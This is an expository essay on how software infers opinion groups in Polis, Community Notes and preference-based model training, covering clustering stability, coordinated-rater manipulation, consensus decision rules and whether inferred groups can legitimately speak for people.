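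Amate and colleagues left UMAP out of their tests because its maps vary from run to run and depend heavily on the settings. They tested OPTICS, a density-based method. In one family of simulated data, OPTICS scored almost zero on the full data and 0.69 after a suitable dimensionality reduction, while k-means scored 0.91 on the full data. So if a density-based method finds no groups among answers to 100 statements, the number of dimensions may be the reason.

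Red Dwarf, an independent Python version of Polis's method, lets researchers rerun the analysis outside Polis. But nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of Polis's combination of PCA and k-means with UMAP or density-based clustering across many Polis conversations, so there is little evidence for claims that one of them finds the "real" opinion groups. An analyst can run a small comparison on a single conversation by choosing the methods before looking at the results, for example three ways to fill in missing responses, three dimension-reduction methods and two clustering methods. Running every combination gives 18 groupings and 153 pairs to compare. Groups that appear in nearly all 18 are much more credible than groups that appear in two.

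Summary figures can remain stable even when group membership changes. In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) divided survey respondents into two clusters after reducing their answers to three dimensions. They repeated the analysis with two dimensions and with no reduction, and the resulting polarization scores correlated at 0.995 or higher. The scores therefore depended little on this choice, but the correlations do not show that the same people were in each cluster every time.

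### What happens after publication

The most direct way to test whether a consultation's groupings last is to ask the same people the same questions a few weeks later and compare the results. Community Notes offers a different kind of evidence, because contributors keep rating notes after X publishes them and the algorithm keeps updating their status. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between November 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their helpful status and disappeared from view.

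Notes on posts about politics had 18% higher odds of disappearing than other notes, and notes on posts about health had 17% higher odds. The odds were 31% lower for notes on posts about science and 20% lower for those on posts about the economy. Notes were also more likely to disappear if the post's author was verified, had many followers or leaned left.

The researchers examined ratings in 15-minute intervals for four hours before and after X displayed each note. The number of ratings jumped as soon as a note appeared, and it jumped much more for notes that later disappeared. To see who was responsible for the jump, the researchers compared raters whose past ratings resembled the note author's with raters who had tended to disagree with the author. The table shows the immediate changes. The last three rows give the change in "helpful" ratings minus "not helpful" ratings per 15 minutes.

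| Change when X displays the note | Notes that kept their status | Notes that lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | +17.3% | +89.5% |
| Balance among raters similar to the author | +0.087 | +0.298 |
| Balance among raters in between | +0.070 | +0.287 |
| Balance among raters dissimilar to the author | −0.011 | −0.083 |

Notes that later disappeared therefore gained more support overall than notes that stayed, but also met more opposition from the author's usual opponents. Under a bridging rule, that opposition can outweigh the extra support. According to Nudo and colleagues, X stops rescoring notes after 14 days to save computation, so a note that loses its status should normally lose it within about two weeks.

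*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* attributes the losses mainly to partisan or strategic rating rather than to poor notes. As evidence, the researchers reran the algorithm without the dissimilar raters' later ratings, and the scores of the lost notes rose. But removing the most negative group of raters would raise the scores of bad notes too. Many opponents may also have first seen the note when X displayed it and had good reasons to reject it.

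The division into similar and dissimilar raters is also uncertain. It comes from a model with 200 dimensions, no penalty for large values, and more than four times as many adjustable numbers as ratings. Such a model can largely memorise the ratings, and the researchers checked its accuracy on the same ratings they used to fit it.

Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after Twitter introduced the bridging algorithm and found that the estimated positions became less polarized. They take this as evidence that the new incentives changed how people behave. If they are right, positions measured under one rule may not hold under another, and rewarding bridging partly alters the division that the system measures.

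### Two clusters over 36 years

Young and colleagues checked a much longer period, using the same 14 questions about social issues, the economy and racial inequality from ten waves of the American National Election Studies, from 1988 to 2024. In each wave, they used k-means to divide respondents into two clusters. They calculated *separation*, the average distance between the clusters' mean answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

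Separation between the clusters rose from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024, with nearly all of the increase between 2008 and 2020. The clusters' relative sizes and the amount of disagreement within them hardly changed. In every wave, one cluster was further left than the other, although the algorithm had no information about party or ideology. A growing share of each cluster also identified with the party and ideology that matched its views. Self-described Democrats and Republicans moved further apart over the same period, which supports the trend without relying on the algorithm's clusters.

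The opinions that separated the clusters changed, however. In 1988, the two clusters held similar views on abortion, but by 2024 they differed substantially. Calling one cluster "the right-leaning group" throughout this period therefore describes its position relative to the other cluster rather than a fixed set of opinions. Different people answered in different years, so the study does not show whether individuals stayed in their groups.

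Young and colleagues also set k to 2 in every wave, so the study does not test whether Americans form two distinct groups. Separation would have risen in the same way in one continuous population whose views on different issues had become more closely linked.

### Comparison with an independent scale

A result is harder to explain as a product of the model if it agrees with a measure that does not use the responses. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (*Science Advances*, 2026) made this comparison for the Community Notes axis in 13 countries. They placed X accounts on an independent political scale based on which members of parliament the accounts followed. They also used an expert survey of political parties to relate the accounts' positions to left and right and to attitudes towards elites.

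Their scale covers the people whose posts received notes, not the raters. They tested how well a person's position on this scale predicts whether the note lies on the positive or negative side of the Community Notes axis. The two are linked because raters tend to approve notes that correct their opponents. They measured success with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person whose post received a note on one side stands further in the expected direction than a randomly chosen person whose post received a note on the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

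Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report an average AUC of 0.808, ranging from 0.729 in Israel to 0.850 in Poland. In the United States, about 95% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress were on one side of zero, and about 95% of those on posts by Democratic members were on the other. This is strong evidence that the main axis reflects a political division that exists outside the model. We would not expect an AUC of 1 even from a perfect axis, since people of any party can share false stories that have nothing to do with politics.

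In Japan and Brazil, the axis reflected attitudes towards elites as well as left and right. But across the 13 countries, predicting from both dimensions together gave an average AUC of 0.813, about the same as the single follower scale. This does not contradict Andreou and Sirivianos's finding of a second axis in the ratings, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested what X's one axis corresponds to and did not test whether the ratings contain another.

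The comparison has some limits. The scale covers only accounts that follow at least three members of parliament, so it leaves out less political users. When the researchers collected the posts, a third of those with published notes were no longer online, compared with 15% of those with unpublished notes. Even a perfect match with left and right would not show that zero on the axis is neutral.

A Polis convener can run a smaller version of this test by asking participants about their party or occupation, leaving those answers out when forming the groups, and comparing them with the groups afterwards. A match would support the groups, but they could still be valid without one, because opinions on a local issue may not follow any of the categories the convener asked about.

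### Coordinated raters

Unlike chance, people who want a particular result can adapt to the method. To measure this risk, an analyst can add simulated participants who answer in a coordinated way, starting at 1% of the total and rising to 2%, 5% and so on. The analyst then records the share at which the groups or the decision changes.

A simple calculation suggests that a small share of coordinated raters may be enough to produce an axis. Suppose 95% of participants give unrelated answers to 98 statements and the other 5% all give identical answers. PCA would find an axis that captures about 5.7% of the variation, nearly as much as the second axis in Taiwan's Uber consultation. An analyst could not tell from the votes alone whether the 5% were a campaign or a community with firmly shared views.

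Most of the research has been on Community Notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated raters with known biases and ran the algorithm on their ratings. The algorithm could fail completely when 5% to 20% of raters acted in bad faith. The exact share depended on how polarized the honest raters were and how strongly they favoured their own side. Coordinated raters could suppress nearly all the helpful notes they targeted while leaving other notes mostly unaffected, which would make a campaign hard to spot from overall statistics. Because the raters were simulated, these results show that such a failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

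*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) used real data from X to estimate how many additional ratings a coordinated group would need to push each note with a below-median score over the publication threshold. For up to 10.7% of these notes, fewer than ten ratings would have been enough. The study shows that a group can create the appearance of support from both sides, a kind of manipulation that bridging was supposed to make difficult.

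The estimate covers only the core model, without X's other safeguards, and does not account for the ratings other contributors would add once they saw the published note. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, so they know the system in detail but also have an interest in how secure it appears.

X has several defences. Contributors need a verified phone number, an account at least six months old and no recent rule violations, according to Nudo and colleagues. Selvam and colleagues report that X looks for groups of accounts that rate together, predicts whether a note's status is likely to flip, and holds back some provisionally helpful notes to collect more ratings. X also delays publishing ratings by 48 hours. The researchers developed further protections in response to their own findings, and X has adopted them.

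Meta's community notes face the same risk with less outside scrutiny. The Oversight Board is concerned that coordinated disinformation networks could abuse the notes, and believes the system can be useful only if it has safeguards against manipulation.

These defences can harm honest participants. Friends who follow the same news, or members of a minority who see the same falsehoods about themselves, may rate the same notes the same way without coordinating. A system that discounts accounts because they rate together could silence these people along with the campaigns. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* acknowledges that the available data cannot clearly separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation. A platform can use information that outsiders lack, such as when accounts were created and how they connect, but outsiders then cannot check whether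 it has excluded the right people.

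## Turning inferred groups into a decision

The harm from a wrong or unstable grouping depends on how the organiser uses it. A few misplaced people hardly matter if the groups only illustrate a report, but if a proposal needs support from every group, moving one boundary can change which proposal wins.

### Group-aware consensus

Polis can rank statements by their *group-aware consensus*, which Small and colleagues define as the product of the estimated agreement rates in all the opinion groups:

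C(c) = Π_g (1 + N_a(g, c)) / (2 + N(g, c))

As before, N(g, c) is the number of votes group g cast on statement c, and N_a(g, c) is the number of those votes that were agreements. The score is highest when every group tends to agree with the statement. Small and colleagues intend it to protect against the "tyranny of the majority" and to respect minority dissent.

The score multiplies the groups' agreement rates, so low agreement in one group lowers it regardless of how many people are in the others. Suppose one group has 900 members and another has 100. If 95% of the large group and 10% of the small group agree with a statement, it has the support of 86.5% of participants but scores only 0.095. A statement that 32% of each group agree with scores higher, at 0.102, despite lacking majority support in either group.

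Each group therefore has something close to a veto, whatever its size. The added 1 and 2 weaken the veto slightly for very small groups. If all ten members of a group reject a statement, its score is multiplied by 1/12, compared with 1/102 for a group of 100. A group that has not voted on a statement contributes a factor of one half, which also lowers the score. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does, because it counts as a vote but not as an agreement.

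The veto protects only minorities that the software separates from everyone else. K-means can leave a small minority inside a larger group, as the example with 20 people at the end of an axis showed, and the minority's votes then move that group's agreement rate by a few points at most. A coordinated campaign whose members all vote alike is more likely to become its own group, which would give it a veto too.

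Scores also fall as the number of groups rises. To reach 0.5, a statement needs an average of about 71% agreement per group when there are two groups, 79% when there are three and 87% when there are five. A convener who adopts every statement above a fixed score therefore sets a stricter test when Polis finds more groups.

### How splitting a group changes the winner

Suppose group 1 has 600 people and group 2 has 400. Statement A gets 90% agreement in group 1 and 60% in group 2, while statement B gets 72% in both. With this many votes, the added 1 and 2 make almost no difference. A scores 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 and B scores 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.52, so A ranks higher.

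Now suppose Polis splits group 2 into two halves of 200 people each, with every vote unchanged. Everyone in one half agrees with A, but only 20% of the other half do, while 72% of each half agree with B. A's score falls to 0.90 × 1.00 × 0.20 = 0.18 and B's falls to 0.72³ = 0.37, so B now leads.

This result is defensible because the new grouping reveals a block of people who mostly don't support A, which group 2's average had hidden. But B would have taken the lead even if Polis had split group 2 at random. About 60% of each half would then agree with A, and A would score 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.32, still below B's 0.37.

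The reason is that the formula gives every group the same weight. If a group with agreement rate p splits into equal halves with rates p + d and p − d, its contribution to the product changes from p to

(p + d)(p − d) = p² − d²

The d² term penalises disagreement within the original group. The p² term appears even when the two halves are identical, because the same people's agreement rate now counts twice. Splitting group 2 at random favours B, which group 2 prefers. Splitting group 1 at random would have extended A's lead, with A scoring 0.49 and B 0.37.

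Other decision rules give different results for the same split. The table compares group-aware consensus with the overall agreement rate, the lowest agreement rate in any group, and the product of the groups' agreement rates, each raised to the power of that group's share of the participants.

| Decision rule | Two groups | Group 2 split at random | Group 2 split by its views on A |
|---|---|---|---|
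| Overall agreement | A 0.78, B 0.72 | A 0.78, B 0.72 | A 0.78, B 0.72 |
| Group-aware consensus | A 0.54, B 0.52 | A 0.32, B 0.37 | A 0.18, B 0.37 |
| Lowest group rate | A 0.60, B 0.72 | A 0.60, B 0.72 | A 0.20, B 0.72 |
| Weighted product | A 0.77, B 0.72 | A 0.77, B 0.72 | A 0.68, B 0.72 |

A random split changes the winner only under group-aware consensus. Under the weighted product, the winner changes when the split exposes a real disagreement, which seems more defensible, but small groups lose most of their power to block a statement. In the earlier example with groups of 900 and 100, the statement with 10% support in the small group would score 0.76 under the weighted product. If an organiser wants small groups to be able to block a proposal, an error in identifying those groups can also block one.

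Such errors are a practical concern, because the number of groups changed in many Polis conversations when Gelauff recomputed it from the final votes. He did not compare the rankings of statements, so it is unknown how often a different statement would have come first.

Near-unanimous statements are safe from this problem. If 95% of participants agree with a statement, the other 5% can make up at most a fifth of any group that contains a quarter of the participants, so at least 80% of that group agrees. In a group containing a tenth of the participants, at least 50% agrees. Moderate overall support doesn't guarantee similar agreement within each group. Before acting on a ranking, a convener can recalculate it for each plausible grouping and see which statements stay near the top.

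### A constitution chosen by agreement across groups

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Saffron Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used group-aware consensus to choose rules for a language model. The experiment built on Anthropic's existing method of training a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution, which the company's own staff normally wrote.

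For the experiment, a representative sample of roughly a thousand US adults used Polis to vote on statements about how an AI system should behave and to add their own. They submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. Polis reported two opinion groups, but Huang and colleagues found that the groups broadly agreed on most statements. The team selected statements with high group-aware consensus, merged those that overlapped and rewrote them as instructions for the model.

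They then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people judged them similarly helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, such as age and disability. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively rather than refuse to answer.

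These results show that a developer can turn a public consultation into a working model without an obvious loss of quality, but not that the opinion groups improved the model. The two constitutions differed in who wrote them, what they covered, how they were worded and how their principles were selected. To isolate the effect of the groups, the researchers would have needed a third model, trained on a constitution made from the statements with the highest overall agreement. If the groups agreed on most statements, that constitution might have been almost the same as the one selected using the groups.

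The number of groups is also weak evidence about American opinion, since two is the fewest that Polis can look for. The agreement is more informative than the grouping, because a misplaced boundary would have mattered little for principles that nearly everyone supported. It would have mattered more for statements near the cutoff, where the choice of groups could decide whether they entered the constitution.

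### Serving the worst-off preference type

Group-aware consensus compares agreement rates. A developer who has fitted reward functions to several preference types can instead look for the model whose worst-off type does best. MaxMin-RLHF, introduced in the section on mixture models, does this. Mukherjee and colleagues write its objective as

max_π min_u E[r_u(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

Here π is the language model being trained, r_u(x, y) is the reward that type u gives to answer y to prompt x, and E is an average over prompts and answers. KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, π_ref, and β sets the weight of the penalty for moving away.

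For example, a developer might choose between three styles of answer for two types of people, who make up 80% and 20% of the annotators.

| Style | Reward for type 1 (80%) | Reward for type 2 (20%) | Average reward | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 2 |
| Balanced | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Cautious | 3 | 6 | 3.6 | 3 |

Averaging favours direct answers, which type 2 annotators dislike. Max-min selects balanced answers, and would do so whether type 2 made up 20% of annotators or 2%.

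This is why a bad estimate of a small type's reward can do so much harm. Suppose the developer has data on few choices by type 2 and estimates its reward for balanced answers as 2.5 instead of 5. Cautious answers now appear to have the highest minimum, so max-min chooses them. Type 1's reward falls from 6 to 3, while type 2's rises by only one point. The same mistake would lower the average for balanced answers from 5.8 to 5.3, and direct answers would still have the highest average.

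Developers are also most likely to estimate small types badly. Mukherjee and colleagues give an error bound for MaxMin-RLHF that is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons from the group. If a minority supplies 500 of 10,000 comparisons, its bound is about 4.5 times as large as with all 10,000. SharedRep-RLHF, their method of sharing data between groups, reduces this error. They tested it on controlling the sentiment of text, mathematical reasoning and single-turn dialogue. Its advantage over MaxMin-RLHF was clearest when the minority was small.

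Identifying the worst-off group remains hard even when data is shared. In one analysis, the extra data needed to apply the max-min rule grows in proportion to 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest difference between groups in how evenly their preferences are spread over the possible answers. Halving Δ therefore requires 16 times as much extra data.

A more basic problem is that Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. Adding 7 to all of type 2's rewards would fit the choices equally well, but type 1 would become the worse-off type for every style, and max-min would switch to direct answers. The average would still rank the three styles in the same order. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as zero for each type before a developer can say who is worst off. One convention sets every type's average reward for the starting model's answers to zero, so that max-min maximizes the average gain of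 the type that gains least from training.

Under that convention, careless annotators can stop training from changing the model at all. If a mixture model puts people who click at random into their own component, its reward function should be flat, because they choose every answer equally often. No change to the model can raise their reward, and any change incurs the penalty for moving away from the starting point. Their value is zero before training and would be negative after any change, so the max-min rule keeps the starting model even if everyone else wants the same improvement. In practice, the estimated rewards would not be exactly flat, and training might optimize the model for accidental patterns in the random clicks.

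Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the group with the lowest reward is also the one whose preferences distinguish least sharply between answers. People with broad tastes can fit that description, but raters who click at random fit it even better. A developer should therefore check each component for careless raters before giving it this much influence, and may want to require a minimum size or amount of data. A minimum would also exclude some real minorities, so setting one involves deciding whom to protect.

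### Selecting statements without groups

An organiser who wants to summarise opinion can avoid these problems by representing people without first dividing them into groups. Halpern and colleagues start from a weakness of listing the most popular statements. If 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, every statement on the list can come from the first set. Polis uses opinion groups to correct this, while Halpern and colleagues look for a selection rule that corrects it without groups.

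They treat the statements as candidates for a committee and each agreement as an approval vote. Suppose the summary has room for k statements. Grossi describes the aim of proportionality roughly as follows: if at least a share m/k of participants agree on m statements, then at least a share m/k of the summary should consist of statements they support. For example, if 30% of participants agree on the same three statements, they would be entitled to about three places in a summary of ten.

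The condition applies to every sufficiently large set of people who agree with each other, even when the sets overlap. One person can belong to a set that agrees about housing and another that agrees about transport. Because the condition covers every such set, nobody has to choose a clustering method, such as k-means, or a number of groups.

It would be impractical to check all those sets one by one, so researchers give each possible summary a score and look for the highest. Grossi describes two scores. *Coverage* counts the people who agree with at least one selected statement. *Harmonic scoring* also gives credit for further statements, but less each time. Someone who agrees with ℓ of the selected statements contributes

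1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/ℓ

Suppose 51 people agree with five statements about lower taxes, 49 others agree with five about better services, and the summary has room for five statements. Each person adds one point for the first included statement they agree with, half a point for the second, and a third of a point for the third. The first tax statement adds 51 points and the first service statement adds 49. The second statements add 25.5 and 24.5. A third tax statement would add 17 points and a third service statement 16.3, so the last place goes to taxes. The summary has three tax statements and two service statements and scores 167, compared with about 116 for five tax statements.

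Four tax statements and one service statement would score just as well on coverage, because everyone would still agree with at least one statement. Grossi associates this score with diversity rather than proportionality. It makes room for more minorities but reflects their sizes less closely.

Splitting or merging opinion groups cannot change either score, because both are calculated from each person's approvals and not from the groups. But the organiser still affects the scores by choosing the summary's length, which determines how large a minority must be to be entitled to a place. The threshold is a fifth of participants for a summary of five statements and a twentieth for a summary of 20. A minority whose members agree only in rejecting what others propose may get no place unless somebody has submitted a statement they can support.

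Grossi points out that these scores usually have to be estimated because participants have voted on only some of the statements. The estimates can be wrong in the same cases as Polis's groups, such as when few members of a minority have seen the statement that would represent them.

Some newer methods write statements instead of selecting from those that participants submitted. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, in *Generative Social Choice*, present a system called PROSE that uses a language model, GPT-4o, to draft statements and to estimate how much each person would agree with them. The summary has a limit of B words. To get in, a statement needs enough strong supporters to justify its length:

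number of supporters × B/n ≥ number of words

With 100 people and a limit of 200 words, a statement of 40 words needs 20 supporters. The system looks for statements with very strong support before accepting those with weaker support. After adding a statement, it removes that statement's supporters from the count and repeats the search for the people who remain.

PROSE uses clustering only to find people for whom the language model might draft a common statement. A poor cluster can waste an attempt or miss a good statement, but it gives no group a veto, because the test for inclusion counts individual supporters. The larger risk is in the approval scores, which are a language model's predictions rather than votes, so someone can count as represented by a statement they have never read.

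### A trial of the summaries

Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, tested whether people notice the difference. The randomised controlled trial used a nationally representative sample and compared three ways of condensing a discussion into a small set of comments. The first was Polis's cluster-based summary. The second came from computational social choice, the field that studies voting rules using computer science, and aimed to represent all perspectives. The third drew on a theory of argumentation and aimed to prevent comments within the same perspective from contradicting each other.

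When participants said how well the summaries represented their concerns, the social-choice method consistently did better than Polis's. This is useful evidence because the arguments for proportional selection are mostly mathematical, and a guarantee about sets of size n/k might have made no difference to anyone's experience.

The trial measured whether people felt represented, not whether a summary led to a better decision. A person can feel represented by a list that includes a favourite statement, even if the list doesn't show a policymaker how to resolve the conflict. Venkat concludes that the social-choice method needs more theoretical work before it fully suits real consultations.

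### What the group-free rules give up

The Computational Democracy Project defends opinion groups mainly as an aid to understanding. A reader can think about a handful of groups and their key statements instead of thousands of participants, and can follow a "more coherent story" about how the groups relate. A proportional summary lacks that story, so it might contain three statements about taxes and two about services without showing whether the same people support all five or whether supporters of one set reject the other.

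An organiser can restore some of this by publishing, for each pair of selected statements, how many people agree with both. In the example above, the number would be 51 for any two tax statements, 49 for the two service statements and zero for a tax statement paired with a service statement, which would make the conflict obvious. But 20 statements make 190 pairs, and most readers would want someone to summarise the table, which would tend to mean using groups or axes again.

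Proportional rules also don't favor common ground. They can select a statement that a fifth of participants love and everyone else detests, because its supporters are entitled to a share of the selection. That is appropriate in a summary meant to show the range of opinion, but not in a list of policies for immediate adoption. Group-aware consensus does favor common ground, so it would rank such a statement far down the list if its opponents dominated any group.

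The difference is greatest when the organiser can choose only one option (k = 1). Coverage and harmonic scoring then both select the statement that the most people support. In the earlier example, this would be A, with 78% agreement, and the people in group 2 who oppose it would get no protection. Proportionality works by sharing out places, which is impossible when there is only one, as when a city must decide whether to build a road.

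In a large consultation that informs a later decision, an organiser can combine the two approaches. A proportional rule can select the statements that go to the decision-makers, and the opinion groups can be included to describe who disagrees with whom. If the grouping is wrong, the description will mislead readers, but it will not have affected which statements were selected.

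## Whether inferred groups can speak for people

Readers may take the description of an opinion group as a statement from its members, even if the groups only describe who disagrees with whom. Predicting the members' views accurately does not justify reading it that way. An exit poll can predict an election almost perfectly, but it gives the pollster no authority to appoint the winner. Conversely, an elected councillor may misjudge her constituents' views and still have the right to speak for them until the next election.

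Nobody elects or joins an inferred group, so its claim to speak for its members depends on whether they recognise it, whether they can contest or leave it, who names it, and who is missing from the data. An organiser can apply these tests loosely if the groups are only used to illustrate a report, but should apply them strictly if a group can block a proposal, as it nearly can under group-aware consensus.

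### Whether members recognise the group

The simplest way to find out whether an inferred group speaks for its members is to ask them, but people readily accept vague descriptions of themselves. In a demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch without telling them it was the same, and they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. An organiser should therefore show participants every group's description, without revealing which is theirs, and ask which fits them best. With two groups, guessing would give 50% correct answers, so a result of 55% would show that most members don't recognise themselves in their group's description.

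*Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) describes a civic leader who did not recognize what Polis found as a consensus, although his objection concerned the agreement it found rather than its groups. Rogier de la Rive Box leads a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam, which tried Polis once. He told Connor by email that Polis had identified a consensus among statements that were unrelated in substance. He thought "consensus" was the wrong word because people reach a consensus by talking in person. His association stopped using Polis, partly for this reason and partly because of worries about data protection.

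Connor argues that Polis's developers have changed the meaning of consensus from something people achieve through discussion to a pattern that a computer finds. If 90% of residents separately agree that buses should run later, they share an opinion, but they have not made concessions to each other or promised to accept the result. Polis can provide good evidence of the shared opinion, but an official who treats it as a settlement may be surprised when residents object to the cost.

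Her evidence is narrower than her conclusion. She used the developers' public interviews, lectures and papers, media coverage, and published Polis data. The Computational Democracy Project did not reply to her, and she found no other public criticism like de la Rive Box's. His experience shows that an organiser can fail to recognise the result, but not how often this happens or what the participants thought. Venkat's randomised trial, in which people felt better represented by a summary made without opinion groups, is stronger evidence about participants. But the participants were asked about a selection of comments, not about whether they belonged in a group.

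### Whether members can contest it or leave

A member of a political party can resign without changing any opinions, but someone who wants to leave a group in Polis can do so only by voting differently. People can also end up in another group without doing anything. Suppose the centres of two groups are at 0 and 10 on a line and Eva is at 4, so k-means puts her in the first group. More people with strong views then join that group and move its centre to −4. The boundary between the groups moves from 5 to 3, and Eva is now in the second group, although her votes have not changed.

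Polis also has no reply function, so a participant cannot answer a statement directly or explain why a group's description is wrong. Connor records two reasons for this from Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis. In 2022, Megill said that most people on social media read without writing, and that voting lets all of them take part with little effort. In a 2016 blog post, he said that leaving out replies produces a matrix, which machines are good at analysing. Both reasons are sound, but participants can object in words only by submitting another statement of up to 140 characters. The convener may reject it, and Gelauff notes that Polis does not tell participants whether their statements were accepted.

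Polis makes it easy to take part without logging in, so conveners often cannot go back to a group's members and ask what they think of the group. Gelauff suggests a more reliable login partly so that conveners can contact participants. Annotators of preference data may have even less control, since a developer can fit a component to their choices and train a model to match it without telling them that the component exists.

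A membership rule that people can read would be easier to contest. The Computational Democracy Project points out that a convener could define an opinion group by the answers to a few hand-picked statements instead of using an algorithm. For example, a group might consist of everyone who agreed with at least two of three statements about closing the city centre to cars. Eva could then see why she was in the group, and new participants could not change her membership. However, the convener would choose the three statements, and so would partly fix the groups in advance.

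### Who names it

Clustering software lists the people in each group and the statements that distinguish them, but someone has to name the group. In Taiwan's Uber consultation, "anti-Uber", "pro-regulation" and "pro-taxi" would all fit the votes of one group, but each name would lead a minister to a different response. The same problem arises with the second axis in Community Notes, which Andreou and Sirivianos call trust in institutions. People at the low end might prefer to call it independence of mind.

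An organiser can reduce this power by asking several people with different views to propose names and letting the group's members choose. Otherwise, the name may reflect how opponents see the group.

Language models can now write the descriptions, but they can also remove the conflict from them. Connor examined an experiment, published in 2023, in which Polis's developers used Anthropic's model Claude on a 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Claude summarised the comments, then wrote new statements that it predicted would win consensus. One was that everyone wants "a safe, supportive, and thriving community".

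The statements that residents had agreed on most were much more pointed. They agreed by 143 votes to 4 that citizens needed more say in the city's development because too many developers with a financial interest were "calling the shots", and by 509 to 23 that officials should abstain from votes on projects to which they had connections. None of Claude's six statements mentioned either complaint. The experiment did not test Claude's statements on residents, and Connor does not claim that these six are typical of what Claude writes. Newer models may do better. Still, a convener can easily avoid the risk by printing the original statements and vote counts next to any generated description.

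### Who is absent

People can be absent because nobody invited them, because they chose not to answer, or because the software left them out. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.76% of Community Notes in Greek script, compared with 10.85% of all notes. When they held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, so the low publication rate seems to come from a shortage of raters rather than from how the publication rule treats Greek notes. Of the language communities they examined, only Hindi remained below the overall rate after the adjustment.

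A bridging rule cannot correct for the absence of people who don't take part, because it can only compare the ratings it receives. *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (2025) says that bridging algorithms in general do not address bias due to omission. Nudo and colleagues found that even among those who do take part, 20% supplied 80% of all ratings.

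Some participants answer few of the questions. In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1973) imagines a poll in which 20% of people support the government, 50% oppose it and 30% do not reply. If a newspaper leaves out the last group, it can report that 29% are in favour and 71% against. Bourdieu found that women left questions unanswered more often than men, and that the gap grew as questions became more political. If passes in a Polis consultation followed the same pattern, women would tend to appear nearer the centre of the map on evenly divided statements, and an analyst might mistake their passes for moderate views.

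To find out who is absent, an organiser usually has to compare participants with the population by age, sex, district or language. This comparison requires the declared categories that inferred groups were supposed to replace. Polis conveners can collect some of this information with meta-statements about participants, such as "I am 55 years or older" in a New Zealand newspaper's consultation on biodiversity.

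### The case for inferred groups

Inferred groups give people some influence over how an organiser classifies them. If the city would record a resident as "male, 45, suburban", the analyst instead groups him by what he says about buses, rents and parks. As Eva's case shows, he does not fully control the result, which also depends on other people and on the software. But grouping him by age and address would not take his views into account at all.

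The method also works without asking people for sensitive information. This protects people who would be in danger if they declared their religion or sexuality, and those who think the city has no right to know. The protection is incomplete because opinions can reveal what people did not declare. For instance, Sorensen and colleagues' procedure recovered a cluster of conservatives without using any political labels.

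Probably the best argument for inferring groups is that it can reveal minorities that have no official category. People who care for a disabled relative may live in every district and vote for every party. If they give similar answers to questions about transport and working hours, their shared problem may show up in the data before anyone has thought to list carers as a group. This works only if the questions cover their problem and there are enough carers for the method to detect, but a fixed list that omits carers cannot reveal them at all.

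Organisers can also publish the code and votes so that critics can try other groupings. The Computational Democracy Project says there is "no one 'right way'" to detect opinion groups. If several methods are defensible, organisers should be able to explain why they chose theirs.

### Same answer, different meaning

Bourdieu's 1972 lecture challenges the idea that an analyst can build public opinion by adding up answers. He argues that polls make three doubtful assumptions: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions have equal weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. He found that polling institutes had asked more than 200 questions about education since the French student protests of May 1968, compared with fewer than 20 between 1960 and 1963. The institutes became interested when education became a problem for politicians. They often asked whether politics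 belonged in secondary schools, but rarely whether the curriculum should change.

Inferred groups avoid part of this criticism because they do not reduce everyone to a single average, and Polis lets participants add their own statements. But most participants submit no statements and only respond to other people's. Distance formulas also treat identical answers as equivalent, even when people meant different things by them.

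Bourdieu has evidence that groups inferred from responses can mislead, because they can depend on which questions are asked. In the surveys he discusses, people in higher social classes gave more liberal answers about morality and upbringing, such as whether education should be less repressive, but were less favourable to changes in power relations between classes, such as strikes by teachers whose jobs were at risk. The same working-class people would therefore appear as a conservative group if an analyst included only the first kind of question, and as a radical group if the analyst included only the second.

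He still says that polls can contribute to social science if researchers handle them carefully. *And Yet It Does Exist!*, a reply written for the lecture's fiftieth anniversary, disputes his main points and presents attention to the methodological problems of polling as a way to strengthen sociology. Better questions can reduce the difficulties he describes, but they cannot settle who has the right to choose the questions.

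The political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguishes sharing an opinion from sharing a social position. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), she argues that people in similar positions tend to have similar experiences and start from similar questions, even if they reach different conclusions. She calls this shared starting point a social perspective and considers it worth representing in its own right.

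Suppose a city proposes a charge for driving into the centre. Nurses who work nights oppose it because no buses run when their shifts end, and wealthy commuters oppose it because they dislike paying. If both vote against every version of the charge, an algorithm that groups people by their votes will put them together. But a night bus would solve the nurses' problem and do nothing for the commuters, so a commuter would be a poor spokesperson for the group. Some nurses may support the charge because they treat patients with asthma, and the algorithm would put them in a different group even though they share the other nurses' working conditions.

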